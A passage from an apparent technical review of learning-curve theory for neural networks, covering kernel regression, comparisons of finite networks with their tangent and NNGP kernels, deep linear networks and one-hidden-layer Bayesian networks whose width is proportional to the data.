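By 500 examples, the regression has learned the linear part almost perfectly but has barely begun to learn the quadratic part. The quadratic error is at first higher than 0.5, its value with no training, because the regression fits the training labels partly with spurious quadratic functions.

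The stages separate more cleanly as the input dimension N0 grows. Bordelon and colleagues showed that with P = αN0ᵏ training examples, for large N0 and α, the regression fully learns the modes of degree below k and learns none of those above k. The error in the degree-k modes falls as 1/α². A large ridge parameter makes the stages less distinct.

### Power laws

The eigenvalues of kernels on real data often fall roughly as a power of their rank. Suppose λᵢ is proportional to i^(−b) and vᵢ² to i^(−a), with no label noise. Without a ridge, step 1 makes κ proportional to P^(−b), so the regression learns roughly the first P modes. The variance in the remaining modes is proportional to P^(−(a−1)). The learned modes keep a small shrinkage error, which cannot fall faster than κ², or P^(−2b). The test error therefore decays as

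P^(−min(a−1, 2b)).

A fixed ridge eventually makes κ proportional to 1/P, so the regression learns only about P^(1/b) modes and the exponent of the error's decay is divided by b. With a = b = 1.5, the error falls as P^(−0.5) without a ridge and P^(−0.33) with one.

For a power-law spectrum without a ridge, the overfitting factor tends to b, so with label noise the test error levels off at bΔ instead of the noise variance Δ. With b = 1.5, overfitting permanently adds half the noise variance to the test error. Lavie and colleagues call overfitting "tempered" when it causes clear but limited harm like this.

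### Tests on real images

Bordelon and colleagues first tested the formula on synthetic targets. A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units and 30 inputs followed the predicted curves for targets of a single degree. A deeper network with 500 units per layer did too, and it began to learn quadratic targets after about 200 examples. They then tested the formula on 8,000 MNIST images with a three-layer tangent kernel, and the theory again matched both kernel regression and trained networks. But they had calculated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from all 8,000 images and labels, including those held out for testing. The experiment therefore supports the formula but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the curve in advance.

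Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, avoided this problem. The theory implies that the training error equals the test error times (ridge/(Pκ))². The eigenvalues of the training kernel give an estimate of ridge/(Pκ), so dividing the training error by the square of this estimate predicts the test error from training data alone. Statisticians have known this method since 1978 as generalised cross-validation. Wei and colleagues proved that it works whenever a local version of the Marchenko-Pastur law holds. They tested it on tangent kernels of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, applied to five image datasets. Over 90 per cent of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. An estimate based on the size of the fitted weights, as in many classical guarantees, rose with P while the true error fell.

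They also estimated power-law exponents. For the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, pretraining on the large ImageNet photo collection slowed the eigenvalue decay from i^(−1.54) to i^(−1.27). The measured error exponent rose from 0.059 to 0.162, even though a flatter spectrum by itself should slow learning. The theory predicted a rise from 0.066 to 0.181, because pretraining had also concentrated the target in the leading modes. The kernels came from finite networks, some of them already trained, so these results confirm the regression formula but don't show that infinite width is a good approximation.

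Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves without building a kernel matrix. They approximated the kernel's eigenfunctions with Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the inputs. These polynomials are orthogonal when the data are Gaussian. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a product of covariance eigenvalues, one for each factor in its leading term, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the degree. For the product of the first two components, the eigenvalue is c₂γ₁γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the variances of those components. The method still needs labelled data to estimate the target's coefficients, but the same coefficients work for every kernel.

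The predicted curves closely matched kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (several million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on small ImageNet images. Three conditions limit the method:

- The kernel's constants must fall quickly with degree. In a test of the eigenvalues on ImageNet images, the ReLU tangent kernel had a bias variance three times its weight variance, which makes it unusually smooth.
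- For kernels such as ReLU, the inputs must vary in many directions, so the team often partly equalised the variances first.
- The data must be roughly Gaussian. Agreement was worse on MNIST and worse still on tabular data, so the simplest datasets were the hardest to predict.

### Finite networks compared with their kernels

Lee and colleagues compared finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 training images. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. They trained the finite networks with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with ranges covering two ways of scaling the weights.

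| Architecture | Finite network | Tangent kernel | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48 | 58 | 59 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61 | 67 | 67 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80–81 | 77 | 78 |

The kernels performed better than the networks unless the networks used pooling, which averages the last layer over image positions. Averaging the predictions of 64 fully connected networks matched the kernel's performance, so a single network's main disadvantage was the variance from its random starting weights. The NNGP kernel usually performed at least as well as the tangent kernel, even though it corresponds to training only the output weights.

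Ordinary training methods can break the correspondence with kernel regression even in wide networks. A learning rate above a critical value moves the weights far from their initial values, and weight decay pulls them towards zero rather than back to those values. With one of the two scalings, weight decay and early stopping together raised the accuracy of the convolutional network without pooling from 61 to 76 per cent, well above that of its kernels. A comparison at a single training-set size can therefore favour either the network or the kernel, depending on the architecture and training method.

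Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared whole learning curves. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and fitted a power law to the error rate as a function of training-set size. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width tangent kernel and 0.185 for the tangent kernel of the finite network at its starting weights. Halving the error therefore requires about 10 times as much data for the network and about 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel. The network's advantage persisted at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels and at learning rates from a tenth to three times the original.

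These networks used a scaling under which they must match the kernel at large enough width, so their error should eventually rise towards the kernel's. With 4,000 training images, the error fell with width at first and then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer on SVHN, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. Finite-width corrections to the kernel may not account for the difference between the network and the kernel, since Vyas and colleagues note that existing corrections still assume much greater widths than people use.

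Networks that learn features still show spectral bias, at least in the order in which they learn different functions. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime on single polynomials, and the kernel's eigenvalues predicted which polynomials took longer to learn. Training time grew as 1/√λ for a polynomial with eigenvalue λ, whereas with a fixed kernel it grows as 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would therefore take 10 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times.

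### Proofs that learned features can do more

Experiments leave open whether some better fixed kernel would match the network. Many theorems rule this out for particular input distributions, for example when the target depends on a few directions of Gaussian inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proves a separation that holds for every input distribution. The inputs are m blocks of m² bits, and the target is true if at least one block satisfies its own hidden condition, a list of bits that must have particular values. A two-layer ReLU network learns any such target to a chosen accuracy in a time of at most

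exp(O(m^(2/3) log² m)),

after one noisy gradient step on the hidden layer and ordinary training of the output weights. Any fixed list of features that can represent all these targets by linear rules needs at least 2^(cm) entries, for some constant c > 0.

The separation is asymptotic. Even if every constant in the exponents were 1, the network's bound would become smaller only when m reached about 130 million. The result also concerns computing time and the number of features, so it does not directly give a learning curve.

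Even a kernel that adapts to the data can need many more training examples than a network. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compares two-layer networks with Recursive Feature Machines, which repeatedly reweight the input directions and refit a kernel. The inputs form K clusters, and a different direction matters in each. The best-fitting network of bounded weight size can learn from a number of examples polynomial in K, because separate units can specialise in separate clusters. No polynomial number is enough for the adaptive kernel, which applies one reweighting to all the clusters.

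## Deep linear networks

A fixed kernel leaves out everything the hidden layers learn. The simplest network in which every layer learns has no activation function, so each unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. With L hidden layers of N units, the output is

f(x) = v·W(L)⋯W(1)x / √(N^L N0) = w·x.

Extra layers don't enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, since f is linear in x at any depth, but they change the learning problem because w becomes a product of weights. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and the target f(x) = x. If the two weights are a and b, every pair with ab = 1 is a solution, including (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but the midpoint of those two, (1.25, 1.25), gives an output of 1.56x. The loss is therefore non-convex, unlike in linear regression, and it has a saddle point where both weights are zero. This non-convexity also complicates gradient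 training, which *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies under mean-field scaling.

Depth also changes the prior. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the entries of w are independent. In a deep linear network they are uncorrelated, but they all share the weights of the upper layers, so if some entries are large, the others probably are too. Training data that constrain w along some input directions therefore also provide information about w along the others.

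### Integrating out the layers

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this model in the proportional limit for arbitrary training inputs and labels. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². (The network has no activation function, so σ does not denote one here.) The input kernel K has entries σ²x·x′/N0, and K(ℓ) is σ²/N times the P × P matrix of inner products between layer ℓ's responses to the training inputs. Suppose the temperature is zero and P is below N0, so the network can fit any labels exactly. The calculation proceeds backwards from the output.

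1. Hold the hidden weights fixed and integrate over the output weights v. The outputs on the training set are then Gaussian with covariance K(L), so Z acquires the factor det K(L)^(−1/2) exp(−½ y·K(L)⁻¹y).
2. Write this factor as an integral over a list t of P auxiliary numbers, in which K(L) appears only as exp(−½ t·K(L)t). Averaging over the incoming weights of one unit in layer L gives (1 + σ² t·K(L−1)t/N)^(−1/2), and the N units together give the N-th power of this.
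3. That power equals the average of exp(−½ u t·K(L−1)t) over a positive number u with density proportional to u^(N/2−1) e^(−Nu/2σ²). The expression from the first step therefore returns, with uK(L−1) in place of K(L).
4. Repeat until only the input kernel is left, multiplied by the product U of L such numbers.

For fixed v, the entries of v·W(L)/√N are independent Gaussian weights with variance σ²|v|²/N. The top two layers therefore act like a single output layer, and v matters only through u = |v|²/N.

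What remains is an integral over u₁, …, u_L of the exponential of

−(N/2) Σ (u_ℓ/σ² − log u_ℓ) − (P/2)(log U + r/U), with r = y·K⁻¹y/P.

The first part comes from the prior. The second measures how well a Gaussian with covariance UK accounts for the labels. Both are of order N, so the saddle-point approximation applies. Setting the derivative with respect to each u_ℓ to zero gives L identical conditions, so all the u_ℓ are equal and

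1 − u/σ² = α(1 − r/u^L).

Li and Sompolinsky call this method back-propagating kernel renormalisation. It multiplies the input kernel by u^L, where u is the only order parameter. In the infinite-width limit α is zero, so u = σ² and does not depend on the data.

For α = 0.5, σ² = 1 and r = 4, the equation with one hidden layer becomes u² − 0.5u − 2 = 0, which gives u = 1.69. The kernel factor u^L is 2.10 for two hidden layers, 3.21 for ten and 3.89 for 100, and it tends to 4 as depth increases. The infinite-width theory predicts a factor of 1 at every depth.

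### Bias and variance

Regression with the kernel u^L K has the average prediction

u^L k(x)·(u^L K)⁻¹y = k(x)·K⁻¹y,

with k(x) as in NNGP regression. The factor cancels, so the average prediction is the same at every width, depth and weight variance. It is the minimum-norm regression of the frozen-layer theory. The variance from one sampled network to another keeps the factor:

u^L [K(x, x) − k(x)·K⁻¹k(x)].

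In *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks*, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) derive the same cancellation for finite networks. They write the network's output distribution as a mixture of Gaussian processes that differ only in scale. At zero temperature every member of the mixture has the same mean, and the average scale multiplies the variance.

For isotropic inputs and a linear teacher with signal S and label noise Δ, the excess test error of one sampled network is

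S(1 − P/N0) + ΔP/(N0 − P) + σ²u^L(1 − P/N0).

The first two terms are the error of minimum-norm regression, and only the third depends on the architecture. In the same setting, σ²r is close to S + ΔN0/(N0 − P). With noiseless labels, σ²r therefore estimates the squared length of the teacher's weights. The minimum-norm solution has only a fraction P/N0 of that squared length, and r corrects for the missing part.

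The effect of width follows from the equation for u. At infinite width, u^L = σ^(2L). As the network narrows and α grows, 1 − r/u^L must shrink, so u^L moves steadily towards r. If the weight noise is small enough that σ^(2L) is below r, narrowing the network raises u^L, and the test error falls as width increases. If the noise is large enough that σ^(2L) is above r, the error rises with width.

The table gives the excess error for N0 = 1,000, P = 500, S = 4, noiseless labels and one hidden layer. The average prediction has an error of 2.00 in every row, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 4. In the last column, the hidden weights stay frozen at their random values.

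| Hidden units N | Trained, σ² = 1 | Trained, σ² = 3 | Frozen, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.63 | 4.11 | 4.22 |
| 250 | 3.19 | 4.55 | 6.00 |
| 600 | 2.96 | 5.14 | 12.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.84 | 5.53 | 4.25 |
| 5,000 | 2.61 | 6.26 | 2.67 |
| no limit | 2.50 | 6.50 | 2.50 |

The third column shows that a smaller network can generalise better even when every network fits the training set perfectly. Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks eliminates this advantage, because it removes the variance and leaves an error of 2.00.

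### Learned and random features

The frozen column comes from Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*. They used the replica method to average over Gaussian training sets. For P below both N and N0, a network with L frozen layers of equal width has the excess error

(1 − P/N0)[S + σ^(2(L+1))(1 − P/N)^L] + ΔP/(N0 − P) + [S(1 − P/N0) + Δ]LP/(N − P).

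The last term diverges at N = P even without label noise, if N is below N0. Training the hidden layers removes this peak. With noisy labels, both kinds of network still have the peak that linear regression has at P = N0, unless a frozen layer is narrower than the input.

The best width also differs between trained and frozen networks. A trained network does best when it is as wide or as narrow as possible, depending on the weight noise. Among frozen networks with more units than examples, an intermediate width can be best, because widening the network preserves more of the signal but increases the variance of the prediction. In the example with σ² = 3, the lowest error in this range is 6.0, at 1,500 units. Frozen networks with far fewer units than examples have a lower error, such as 4.22 at 50 units, because the error does not depend on σ² below N = P, but they still do worse than always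 predicting zero.

In very wide networks the advantage of learning features almost vanishes. To first order in P/N, the errors with and without feature learning both change by L(P/N)[(1 − P/N0)(S − σ^(2(L+1))) + Δ]. For the example with σ² = 1 and 5,000 units, this predicts an increase of 0.15 over the infinite-width error. The actual increases are 0.11 with feature learning and 0.17 without. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues therefore warn that a first-order correction to the infinite-width theory cannot show whether learned features help. Error also changes with width when features are not learned, so such a change is not by itself evidence of feature learning.

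They assumed replica symmetry, which should be exact for frozen layers but might fail when all layers learn. In both cases, their predictions agreed with numerical simulations and other calculations, including Li and Sompolinsky's result for layers of equal width.

### Networks narrower than the training set

If N is less than P, random hidden layers pass on too few independent signals for the output weights to fit arbitrary labels. The hidden weights have to change so that the labels lie in the N-dimensional space that the last layer can reach. K(L) also has no inverse in this regime, so the intermediate steps at zero temperature require a pseudo-inverse and an extra constraint. Li and Sompolinsky show that the final equation for u still holds at every α, because the input kernel has full rank when P is below N0. The test error changes smoothly as N crosses P.

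Large weight noise has a different effect on the two sides of this point. For one hidden layer, the distribution of u is proportional to

u^((N−P)/2−1) exp(−Nu/2σ² − Pr/2u).

When N exceeds P, the power of u grows, and only the prior's exponential keeps u from becoming large. As σ² increases, u grows like σ²(1 − α) and the test error diverges. When N is below P, the power of u decays, so the data limit u even under an extremely broad prior. The variance then levels off, with σ²u^L approaching ασ²r/(α − 1). In the example from the table, this limit is 8 at 250 units, so the excess error is at most 6.

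### Depth and the Bayesian evidence

The Bayesian evidence is the probability that a model assigns to the training labels before seeing them, and it equals Z up to a constant. For a Gaussian process with covariance UK, the logarithm of the evidence is

−(P/2)(log U + r/U) + constant,

which has its maximum at U = r. The limit of 4 in the worked example is therefore the scale that a statistician would choose by maximising the evidence. The saddle-point equation shows why depth leads there. If u^L is to stay finite as L grows, u has to approach 1. With σ² = 1 the left-hand side then vanishes, which forces u^L to equal r.

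*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) solves the single-output model exactly at zero temperature, for any depth, any widths and any training set with P no larger than N0. The evidence is written in terms of Meijer G-functions, which are special functions defined by contour integrals. The variance of a prediction is proportional to a ratio of two of these functions. In the proportional limit at fixed depth, the formula reduces to the equation for u.

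The exact solution also covers networks whose depth grows. When the width is much larger than both P and L, and σ² = 1, the result depends on the architecture only through the effective depth λ = LP/N. The equation for u shows where this combination comes from. For F = u^L and large L, u is close to 1 + (log F)/L, and substituting this gives

F(1 + (log F)/λ) = r.

With r = 4, the factor F is 1.25 at λ = 0.1, 2.22 at λ = 1, 3.55 at λ = 10 and 3.95 at λ = 100. For 100 examples, a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has the same effective depth as one with 100 layers of 10,000 units. At fixed r, doubling the depth has the same effect as doubling the training set.

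Hanin and Zlokapa then let depth, width and training-set size all grow in proportion. With σ² = 1, the predictions become those of a shallow network whose weight variance maximises the evidence. Choosing that variance for a shallow network requires the labels. The best value is (σ²r)^(1/(L+1)), which in the example is 2 for one hidden layer and 1.13 for ten. It approaches 1 with depth whatever the data, so one can set σ² = 1 in a deep network without using the data.

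The evidence is much higher for deeper networks. In the worked example with 1,000 units per layer, Hanin and Zlokapa's expansion puts it at about e^(−209) of its maximum for one hidden layer and about e^(−42) for ten. But the test error of a single sampled network also rises with depth, from 2.84 for one layer to 3.60 for ten and 4.00 in the limit. When Hanin and Zlokapa call the limiting predictions optimal, they are referring to the evidence. In the noiseless example, the variance at that scale equals the squared error of the average prediction, so the spread between sampled networks accurately measures uncertainty, but the average prediction is no better than with any other architecture.

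The result is also sensitive to σ². According to Li and Sompolinsky, u^L has a finite limit at large depth only if σ²(1 − α) is below 1, and the limit is then

ασ²r / [1 − σ²(1 − α)].

For α = 0.5 and σ²r = 4, the evidence-maximising value of σ²u^L is 4. In the deep network, σ²u^L is 1.33 if σ² = 0.5 and 12 if σ² = 1.5, and it diverges once σ² reaches 2. This still allows a wider range of σ² than the infinite-width theory, in which σ^(2L) goes to zero or infinity unless σ² is exactly 1.

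### Simulations, training-set size and temperature

Li and Sompolinsky tested their theory on clustered data. The training inputs were the centres of P clusters, the test inputs were noisy copies of those centres, and a noisy linear teacher supplied the labels. With one hidden layer, the simulated error fell with width at small weight noise and rose at large weight noise, as predicted. As depth increased, the error fell to a finite value, rose to a finite value or diverged, depending on σ², α and r. The average prediction stayed constant throughout, so the change in error came entirely from the variance. They found the same two effects of width in early-stopped gradient descent, where the variance of the initial weights corresponds to σ², but the agreement was only qualitative.

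With noisy Gaussian data, the peak in error where the number of examples P equals the number of inputs N0 comes entirely from the average prediction. The variance falls to zero as P approaches N0 from below, scaling roughly as (1 − P/N0)^(1/(L+1)). Above N0, only one linear function minimises the training error, so at zero temperature every deep linear network makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares. In the simulations with a linear teacher, the lowest error occurred with more examples than inputs. When each cluster had a random label, the lowest error occurred with fewer examples than inputs, because a linear function needs many input dimensions to fit such labels.

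At a positive temperature T, the inverse of u^L K becomes the inverse of u^L K + T·I. The kernel factor u^L then no longer cancels from the average prediction, and T/u^L acts as the ridge on the input kernel. In Li and Sompolinsky's example with random cluster labels, zero temperature was best for P/N0 = 0.1 and 0.25, while a positive temperature was best for ratios between 0.75 and 1.

### Several outputs and convolutions

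With D outputs, u becomes a D × D matrix. It has the same eigenvectors as YᵀK⁻¹Y/P, where Y is the P × D table of labels, and each of its eigenvalues obeys the single-output equation with the matching eigenvalue as r. Suppose two combinations of outputs have r = 4 and r = 0.25, with α = 0.5, σ² = 1 and one hidden layer. Their factors are 1.69 and 0.68, so the learned scale is larger for the first combination than for the second. A single output usually mixes several combinations, so its error need not rise or fall steadily with width or depth.

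Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, proved an exact version of this picture for finite networks. Each hidden layer contributes one random D × D matrix, where D is the number of outputs. The matrix follows the Wishart distribution, which describes the sample covariance of N Gaussian vectors with D entries. With these matrices fixed, the outputs are Gaussian, so their overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. The result requires every hidden layer to have more than D units. For ten layers of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs and ten outputs, it reduces an integral over about 10 million weights to one over 550 numbers.

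For a single output, the Wishart matrix reduces to the number u from the layer-by-layer calculation, and Nu/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. The saddle-point equation therefore approximates an integral that can also be evaluated exactly. With one hidden layer of 10 units, five examples, σ² = 1 and r = 4, the exact average of u is 1.73. The proportional limit gives 1.69, an error of under 3 per cent even for a network this small.

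Bassetti and colleagues also study single-output linear convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input. Here the matrices have one row and column for each position, and the number of channels replaces the width. The infinite-width kernel computes the similarity of two inputs by summing the products of their values at matching positions, with equal weights. With finitely many channels, the data can change those weights and add products of values at different positions, so the network can learn which parts of the input matter even without an activation function.

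Under mean-field scaling, some of this learning survives at infinite width with a fixed training set. For one hidden layer, one output and zero temperature, the calculation gives

u/σ² = 1 + (y·K⁻¹y)/u.

If y·K⁻¹y = 2 and σ² = 1, u is 2, whereas standard scaling gives 1. Mean-field scaling makes the labels' influence grow with N at the same rate as the prior's, so the scale still depends on the labels.

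### What linearity rules out

The hidden layers of a single-output network do adapt to the labels. With one hidden layer, Li and Sompolinsky find the average hidden kernel to be

σ²(1 − 1/N)K + σ²yyᵀ/(Nu).

Each entry changes only by order 1/N, but the changes add up along the direction y, where yyᵀ/N has an eigenvalue |y|²/N of order 1. The layer thus makes inputs with similar labels more alike. At zero temperature, this does not affect the average prediction. *Lecture notes* (2026) describes the kernels in this limit as behaving as if only their overall scale had changed.

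A fully connected linear network with one output therefore cannot learn which input directions matter. Hanin and Zlokapa show that, after training, the part of its weight vector in directions the training inputs don't cover is equally likely to point in any of those directions, and the data determine only its length. A target that depends on 10 of 1,000 input variables is as hard to learn as one that depends on all of them. The network also cannot reproduce any nonlinear part of the target, however many examples it is trained on.

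The theory makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, so it also applies when a fixed nonlinear layer precedes the trained linear ones, with K as the kernel of that fixed layer. The network can then learn nonlinear functions, but its average prediction at zero temperature is still that of regression with a fixed kernel. When the trained layers themselves are nonlinear, integrating over even one of them is hard. Li and Sompolinsky could extend their equation to ReLU networks only approximately, and the theory of Baglioni and colleagues for deep nonlinear networks of finite width is also approximate.

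## One trained nonlinear hidden layer with width proportional to data

In a linear network, the average over the hidden weights is a Gaussian integral that can be computed exactly. An activation function makes the integral intractable in general. For one hidden layer, Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, argue that the intractable part becomes Gaussian when P and N are large. Their result resembles the one for a linear network, with the NNGP kernel replacing the linear kernel. They use the actual training set instead of averaging over many. Pacelli (2023), in *A data-agnostic statistical mechanics approach for studying deep neural networks*, argues that such averages require data distributions too simple for images.

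### Integrating out the weights

The output weights have prior variance 1/λ₁, and the hidden weights have prior variance 1/λ₀. K is the NNGP kernel on the training set, including the factor 1/λ₁. The activation σ is odd, like tanh or the error function erf.

1. Write the Gaussian factors for the labels as a Fourier integral over a list t of P auxiliary numbers. The integral over the output weights is then Gaussian. For each hidden unit it leaves a factor e^(−g²/2), where g = (1/√(λ₁N)) Σₘ tₘσ(hₘ) and hₘ = w·xₘ/√N0 is the number arriving at the unit for example m.
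2. Over random hidden weights, the hₘ are jointly Gaussian, but g is a sum of nonlinear functions of them. Treat g as Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance t·Kt/N.
3. The average of e^(−g²/2) is then (1 + t·Kt/N)^(−1/2), and the N independent units give the N-th power of this.
4. As in the linear calculation, this power equals the average of exp(−½ q t·Kt) over a positive number q with density proportional to q^(N/2−1) e^(−Nq/2). The integral over t is now Gaussian as well, so only the integral over q remains.

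The partition function becomes an integral of e^(−N S(q)/2) over the single order parameter q. After eliminating the second order parameter that Pacelli and colleagues carry along, the effective action is

S(q) = q − log q + (1/N)[log det(qK + T·I) + y·(qK + T·I)⁻¹y].

As in the linear case, the terms q − log q come from the prior, and the bracketed term comes from the labels. When P is much smaller than N, the prior keeps q at 1 and the network reduces to NNGP regression. When P is comparable to N, the labels shift q away from 1.

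### The test error

At zero temperature the minimum of S satisfies

1 − q = α(1 − s/q), with s = y·K⁻¹y/P,

and the positive solution is q = ½[1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αs)]. For a new example (x₀, y₀), with k listing the kernel values between x₀ and the training inputs, the test error is

[y₀ − k·K⁻¹y]² + q[K(x₀, x₀) − k·K⁻¹k].

As in linear networks, the width changes the variance (the second term) but not the squared bias (the first). At a positive temperature, q also affects the bias, and one has to minimise S numerically.

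s compares the labels with the outputs of a random, infinitely wide network, and would be close to 1 if such a network had produced the labels. Again, narrowing the network moves q from 1 towards s. For s = 4, q is 1.23 at a load of 0.1, 2 at a load of 1 and 3.26 at a load of 10. For s = 0.25, q is 0.93, 0.5 and 0.27 at the same loads. Finite width therefore lowers the test error if s is below 1 and raises it if s is above 1. With s = 4, about 26 hidden units per training example are required to bring the variance within 10 per cent of its infinite-width value.

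Increasing λ₁ shrinks K and raises s in the same proportion. For large λ₁, q grows like √λ₁ and the variance falls like 1/√λ₁. A stronger penalty on the output weights should therefore reduce the error at any width, and eventually the width should stop affecting it because only the bias is left. Pacelli and colleagues saw both effects in networks trained on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and on 500 MNIST images.

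### The link to Student's t processes

As a function of t, the factor (1 + t·Kt/N)^(−N/2) has the form of a multivariate Student's t density, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. Pacelli and colleagues therefore propose replacing the Gaussian process with a Student's t process when P is comparable to N. In this approximation, the outputs of a random network are Gaussian with covariance qK, where q is drawn from a gamma distribution. A Student's t process has the same structure, except that 1/q is drawn from a gamma distribution instead of q.

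The random scale explains why the infinite-width theory needs N to be much larger than P, not just large. Under the prior, q differs from 1 by about √(2/N), or 4 per cent for 1,000 units, so any ten outputs look Gaussian. But P numbers determine their common scale to within about √(2/P). With 1,000 units, a thousand labels are therefore as informative about q as the prior is, and they can move it far from 1. Pacelli and colleagues note that Tracey and Wolpert had already found the same criterion for Student's t processes, in which s determines whether the process has a larger or smaller variance than the Gaussian process with the same kernel.

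### What the Gaussian step requires

For a frozen layer, Gaussian equivalence relies on random inputs, with the weights held fixed. Here the inputs are the fixed training set, and the randomness comes from one unit's weights. The terms tₘσ(hₘ) are correlated whenever training inputs overlap, so the central limit theorem for independent terms does not apply. The Breuer-Major theorem of 1983 covers sums of nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables, and Bardet and Surgailis later extended it to sums with unequal coefficients, such as the tₘ.

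The theorem requires the correlations to be weak. With Cₘₙ = xₘ·xₙ/(λ₀N0), the sum

Σₘ |Cₘₙ|^R

must stay bounded for every n as P grows. R is the Hermite rank of the activation, the lowest degree in its expansion in Hermite polynomials. For independent Gaussian inputs, different examples have overlaps of about 1/√N0, so the sum is of order P/N0^(R/2). Any activation with a linear part, including erf, tanh and ReLU, has rank 1. The guarantee then holds only for P up to about √N0, which is 28 examples for inputs with 784 entries.

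Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit far too pessimistic. A purely linear activation also has rank 1, but the calculation is exact for it at any P, because a sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian no matter how strongly they are correlated. They also checked σ(h) = h + a(h² − 1) directly and found that g is Gaussian for typical t when P is proportional to N0. Subtracting the linear part from an odd activation raises its rank to 3, which restores the guarantee. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the one-layer result is exact in the proportional limit.

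The step fails if one tₘ is much larger than the rest, because g is then essentially a single value of σ, which for erf is bounded and so cannot be Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such lists t contribute negligibly to Z. The theorem does not guarantee the step for real data, because images of the same class overlap far more than independent inputs do. Activations with a nonzero mean, such as ReLU, give g a nonzero mean, which adds a correction to the kernel and leaves the equations without a closed solution even at zero temperature.

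The theory also assumes that the network can fit every training example, so Pacelli and colleagues do not expect it to hold when P is much larger than N. Once P approaches the number of weights, hidden units can develop localised, convolution-like weights, which no rescaling of K can describe.

### The numerical test of 2024

Pacelli and colleagues compared their zero-temperature formula with networks sampled at T = 0.001 and found small mismatches. Runs at such low temperatures can take about 5 million steps to settle, and the order parameters change rapidly with temperature near zero. Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) reported a more careful test in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*, published in Physical Review Letters. They solved for q numerically at several temperatures and compared the predicted error with long Langevin runs.

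The networks had erf units and a single output, and learned regression tasks on MNIST images with 784 pixels and greyscale CIFAR-10 images with 1,024 pixels. In one series, the load was fixed at 1/4 while N varied, so the training set grew with the network. In another, P stayed at 1,000. For N = P = 1,000 and T = 0.01, the sampler generated 50 million weight configurations.

The step size made no visible difference at T = 0.01, but at higher temperatures large steps biased the measured error, sometimes pushing it past even the infinite-width prediction. With steps of 0.0001, the measurements fell on the theoretical curve.

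Baglioni and colleagues found very good agreement between theory and experiment at all the temperatures, training-set sizes and penalties they tried. Narrow networks deviated slightly, which is unsurprising because the theory assumes large N. With P fixed at 1,000, finite-width networks had lower error than the infinite-width limit on MNIST and higher error on CIFAR-10, and the gap shrank as the networks widened.

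Lower temperatures always reduced the error on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the error curves for T = 0.03 and T = 0.1 crossed as the width changed, which the theory also predicted. At T = 0.1, increasing λ₁ reduced the error at all three widths tested and brought their errors closer together. For the hidden weights, the theory predicts that classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 is highest at a λ₀ between 0 and 1.

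The experiments measured only the total test error, so they support the single scale factor indirectly. If the single factor is right, it severely limits what a fully connected layer can gain from finite width. The factor q enters the predictions only through the ratio q/λ₁, so an infinitely wide network with penalty λ₁/q makes the same predictions. For example, at a load of 1 with s = 0.25, doubling λ₁ in the infinite network reproduces the finite one. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a finite network with one fully connected hidden layer can never beat an infinite one with the best λ₁. Narrow networks therefore have an advantage on MNIST only when λ₁ is held fixed. This may also explain why the fully connected kernels did so well in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

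### Convolutional layers reweight pairs of patches

A convolutional layer applies each of its filters to n patches of the image. Let Kⁱʲ(x, x′) be the similarity between patch i of image x and patch j of image x′, as measured by random filters. With infinitely many filters, the kernel is the average of Kⁱⁱ over positions, so it compares only patches at the same position. Aiudi and colleagues repeated the one-layer calculation with P proportional to the number of filters and found that an n × n matrix replaces the single factor q, as in linear convolutional networks. Their derivation requires a multivariate version of the Breuer-Major theorem and a fixed number of patches as the images grow.

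The table compares the kernels, leaving out constant factors. The last column counts the independent factors for a 28 × 28 image cut into 16 patches of 7 × 7 pixels.

| Layer, one output | Infinite width | P proportional to width | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | K | qK | 1 |
| Local filters, different at each position | Σ Kⁱⁱ | Σ qᵢKⁱⁱ | 16 |
| Convolutional, same filters everywhere | Σ Kⁱⁱ | Σ qᵢⱼKⁱʲ | 136 |

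For a small load, the change in qᵢⱼ is proportional to

ỹ·Kⁱʲỹ − Tr(KⁱʲK⁻¹), with ỹ = K⁻¹y,

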